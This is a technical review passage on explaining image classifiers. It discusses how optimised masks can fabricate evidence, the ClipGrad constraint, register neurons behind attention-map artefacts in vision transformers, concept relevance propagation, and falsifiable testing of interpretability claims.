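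A test on a black picture avoids this problem. Zhang and McMillan optimised masks on an all-black image towards each of the 999 classes the network did not already predict. The masks succeeded for 94.7% of the classes on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50. A mask that blends black with a fill colour at each pixel can draw a pattern, and here that pattern was the only possible source of evidence. Fong and Vedaldi's masks had drawn shapes in the sky in much the same way.

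A high insertion score therefore shows that the chosen pixels, together with the shape of the mask, are enough for the prediction, but not that they are the reason for the original prediction. This problem matters most for methods that optimise the score directly. But optimisation alone doesn't cause it, since extremal masks also maximise the score and had a ρ of only 0.368 and 0.408. These masks have to be smooth, which probably makes it harder for them to form patterns.

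### ClipGrad

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the search for the masks. At each convolutional layer, it compares every activation with its value on the original photograph. If the next update would push the activation further from that value, ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero. For example, if a neuron's activation was 2 on the photograph and is 3 on the masked picture, the search may lower it but not raise it. This rule is called value matching. A looser rule only stops the search from activating neurons that were inactive on the photograph.

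The table shows results for VGG16 on ImageNet. The last column is the share of classes that the method could produce from a black picture.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ | Black picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised masks without ClipGrad | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| Value matching | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| Looser rule | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
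| One-sided value rule | 0.557 | 0.080 | 0.424 | 95.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | Not tested |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | Not tested |

Value matching and the looser rule both still have higher insertion scores than the established methods, and both bring ρ down to the usual range. Relying on ρ alone would be a mistake, because the one-sided rule has an ordinary ρ but its masks can still draw almost any class on a black picture.

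ClipGrad alters the backward pass, as guided backpropagation does, but only to steer the search for masks. The masks still have to raise the logit when the network runs normally. With value matching, ClipGrad takes 1.58 seconds per map, compared with 6.34 for RISE and 33.5 for extremal masks.

The evidence is weaker for transformers. On DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, the researchers removed patch tokens instead of channels. The ratio was 0.453 without ClipGrad and 0.397 with value matching, but AttnLRP, which optimises nothing, had 0.467. Two other tests separated the two kinds of mask more clearly. On a black picture, the masks without ClipGrad succeeded for 99.5% of the classes, and those with value matching for 0.1%. In the insertion test, the masks without ClipGrad also moved the last attention layer's output further from its value on the original photograph, with a cosine similarity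 of 0.826 against 0.918. This is less surprising because value matching restrains that output directly. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that ρ has no threshold for a bad explanation and that it depends on replacing channels with zero. Replacing them with their means sometimes gave ratios above 1.

### Neurons behind faults in attention maps

Studying neurons can also explain a fault in a heat map. The attention maps of many vision transformers have bright spots in empty parts of the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the spots in DINOv2 to about 2% of the tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens mostly belonged to patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain sky.

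The outliers held little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole picture. A simple classifier given one outlier token recognised types of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses redundant patches as storage. When they trained networks with a few extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, the outliers disappeared.

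Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, got a similar result without retraining. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they found that fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer were consistently very active at the outliers. They then added one empty token. For each of these register neurons, they copied its highest activation to the added token and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the added token and the spots vanished from the attention maps. Changing random neurons had little effect.

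Classification accuracy stayed the same when the researchers moved the register neurons' activations, at 71.3% for the base model. But it fell by about 20% when they set these neurons to zero instead. An ordinary ablation would have shown that the neurons matter, but not that the location of their activations in the picture is almost irrelevant. Researchers also couldn't have found the neurons' role by looking for objects that activate them.

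For OpenCLIP, the cleaner maps also matched the outlines of objects better. The average overlap rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, although the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. For DINOv2, the overlap hardly changed.

The same study makes a rare direct comparison between changing pixels and changing neurons. CLIP can misclassify an object when someone writes the name of another object on it. On about 1,000 such photographs, the written word caused this error 50.5% of the time. Painting over the text with its average colour reduced the error rate to 7.6%. Using the register neurons to move outliers onto the text patches reduced it to 7.5%, because a patch that becomes an outlier loses its local content.

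Jiang and colleagues point out that they changed about 0.02% of the neurons, whereas painting over the text changed about 10% of the picture. This comparison makes the neuron method sound more selective than it is, since both methods erase the same patches and need a text detector to find them. They also call the method neuron ablation, but it activates the neurons where the text appears. Still, the nearly equal results are good evidence that the text patches caused the errors.

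### A clean map can still be wrong

A cleaner attention map is not necessarily more faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this on DINOv2 models trained with registers. In the last layer, they let the class token receive information only from the patches or only from the registers, and compared the result with the normal output. The patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly in the two smaller models, but not in the two larger ones. In the largest model, the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches did. A classifier trained on the normal output also did poorly when it received only the patch information from the larger models.

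The attention map over the patches therefore leaves out much of what a large model uses at that stage. The information in the registers came from the picture, but the last layer's map can't show which parts it came from. Some of it may not belong to any one place. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) cites evidence that registers encode properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, blur and style.

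*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports a similar problem in another kind of map, which scores each patch by how closely its final token resembles the class token. The top-scoring patch fell inside the object's bounding box in only 42.7% of photographs for a vision transformer, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. Registers removed the outliers but left the transformer's rate at 41.5%.

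They then masked patches in the photographs. Masking the half that the map scored highest did not reduce ViT-B/16's accuracy, while masking the lowest-scoring patches reduced it sharply. Shi and colleagues think training spreads information about the object into background tokens, so a background token can closely resemble the class token even though the pixels underneath it are useless.

Bright spots in the attention maps also do not always coincide with outliers. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that registers clean up the attention maps of DINOv2. But they found bright spots in one DINOv2 model whose tokens had ordinary lengths. They also found outliers in several small models, whereas Darcet and colleagues had found them only in large versions of DINOv2. Searching for neurons by looking for unusually long tokens may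 therefore miss some causes of misleading maps.

### Choosing channels by region

Researchers can also start from a region of the picture, find the channels linked to it and remove them. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, sends each channel's activations back through the network to produce one picture per channel. Small trained corrections adjust the brightness and contrast of the signal on the way. Shu then marked the tail of one Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of their picture's energy fell on the tail:

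share for channel i = energy of picture i inside the region / total energy of picture i

The energy is the sum of the squared pixel values. Shu removed channels in this order while the network classified all the Birman test photographs. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the tail channels were removed first, 0.83 if the order was random and 0.88 if the tail channels were removed last.

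A ranking from one photograph thus predicted which channels mattered for other photographs of the same breed. It is less clear that the tail was the reason. Channels that respond strongly to the tail may respond to fur or to cats in general, and removing them would lower the probability in either case. Ranking channels by their response to the cat's face or to the wall behind the cat, or measuring the effect on other breeds, would help to distinguish these explanations.

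Shu's pictures also show cancellation on a larger scale than in the toy network. The channels with positive weights for a class and those with negative weights both produce pictures of the whole scene, including the background, but their sum shows mostly the object. A heat map that marks only the object could therefore hide large background contributions that cancel out. However, Shu trained the corrections to make the combined channels resemble the photograph, which may exaggerate how much of the scene each channel contains. In a vision transformer, adding the two groups did not concentrate the picture on the object.

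### One heat map per neuron

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) gives each important neuron its own heat map. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on LRP. The method has four steps:

1. Pass the relevance back from the chosen class to a hidden layer.
2. Add up the relevance in each channel and rank the channels.
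3. For one channel, set the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero and continue back to the pixels.
4. Show other pictures in which that channel had the most relevance.

With LRP's positive-only rule below the neurons, CRP produces a map of the toy picture for each neuron, with values of (1, 1, 0) for h1, (−0.5, −0.5, 0) for h2 and (0, 0, 0.5) for h3. These add up to the ordinary map of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The separate maps show that x1 and x2 raise the score through h1 and lower it through h2.

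In the fourth step, Achtibat and colleagues select example pictures for a neuron by relevance rather than by how strongly they activate it, because a strong activation may have little effect on the prediction. The network may use the same channel for different purposes, so the examples can differ between classes.

In one example, a network recognised a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary heat map mainly marked the head. Using CRP, the researchers found that the most relevant channel responded to a dotted texture on the bird's body, while others responded to a red spot and to black eyes on the head. This is a clear improvement on the ordinary map, which could not distinguish the colour of the eye from its shape. However, the researchers named the channels by interpreting example pictures, and a channel that responds to several unrelated things could easily get the wrong name.

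CRP also depends on the LRP rule. With the basic rule, the map for h2 would be (−1, −1, 0). CRP only blocks the backward signal, so it doesn't test what happens when the channel is missing. Achtibat and colleagues test that separately, by switching off the most relevant channels to see whether a suspected artefact decided a prediction.

Researchers still use the method outside image classification. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that processes DNA sequences, to compare which letters drive the same filter for different cell types.

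In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024) move further from heat maps by describing the interactions between neurons as a causal graph, which they suggest could guide repairs. They report that their explanations are more stable and faithful than those from standard attribution methods. One of their objections is that standard methods are vulnerable to false correlations the model has learned. But if the model uses such a correlation, as the horse classifier used the copyright notice, a faithful explanation should include it.

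### Untested intuition

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers who study heat maps or single neurons too often treat appealing pictures or labels as evidence. A map that marks a cat's ears looks right even if the network didn't use them, and an edge detector can produce a similar map. A neuron that responds to cats may have little effect on the output, even though it seems responsible for recognising them.

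Even the image that activates a neuron most can be misleading. In an example borrowed from other work, a neuron responds to random static, but the image calculated to activate it most is a plain grey square.

They want researchers to state predictions that an experiment could refute, and they illustrate this with four versions of a claim about neurons that respond to particular features:

- **Very weak:** Such neurons are the foundation of how networks work. No result could refute this.
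- **Weak:** If such neurons matter, we should be able to find some. Finding them doesn't show that the network uses them.
- **Average:** If the network needs them for its best accuracy, removing them should lower accuracy.
- **Strong:** Removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage.

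The 2018 ablation study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues had already come close to the strong version, since it linked the selectivity of units to the damage that ablating them did to particular classes, and compared real units with random combinations of units. But a random combination doesn't represent anything specific, so the study did not test the alternative that Leavitt and Morcos describe.

The rerouting study meets their standard well. It tests the assumption that a high insertion score reflects the original computation, includes a control with random channels, and finds a clear counterexample. The register study also made a risky prediction, that moving a few activations would move the outliers, and it held. The idea that the cleaner maps explain the network better held up less well. People had good reason to find those maps convincing, but for large models, Lappe and Giese's experiment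 contradicts what the maps seem to show. Leavitt and Morcos warned about this kind of mistake.

Shu's experiment falls between the average and strong versions. It compares the ranking with random and reversed orders, but it uses one region of one cat and doesn't test whether the damage is specific to that region. The flicker example on its own is weaker still, because it contains no prediction that could have failed.

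Leavitt and Morcos also repeat their objection that ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop its selective neurons. This objection matters much less for explaining one prediction, because the prediction depends on the neurons the network has.

Their last demand is to test explanations on people. The rerouting, register and region-ranking experiments measured only networks. Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study and report that CRP had advantages over ordinary heat maps.
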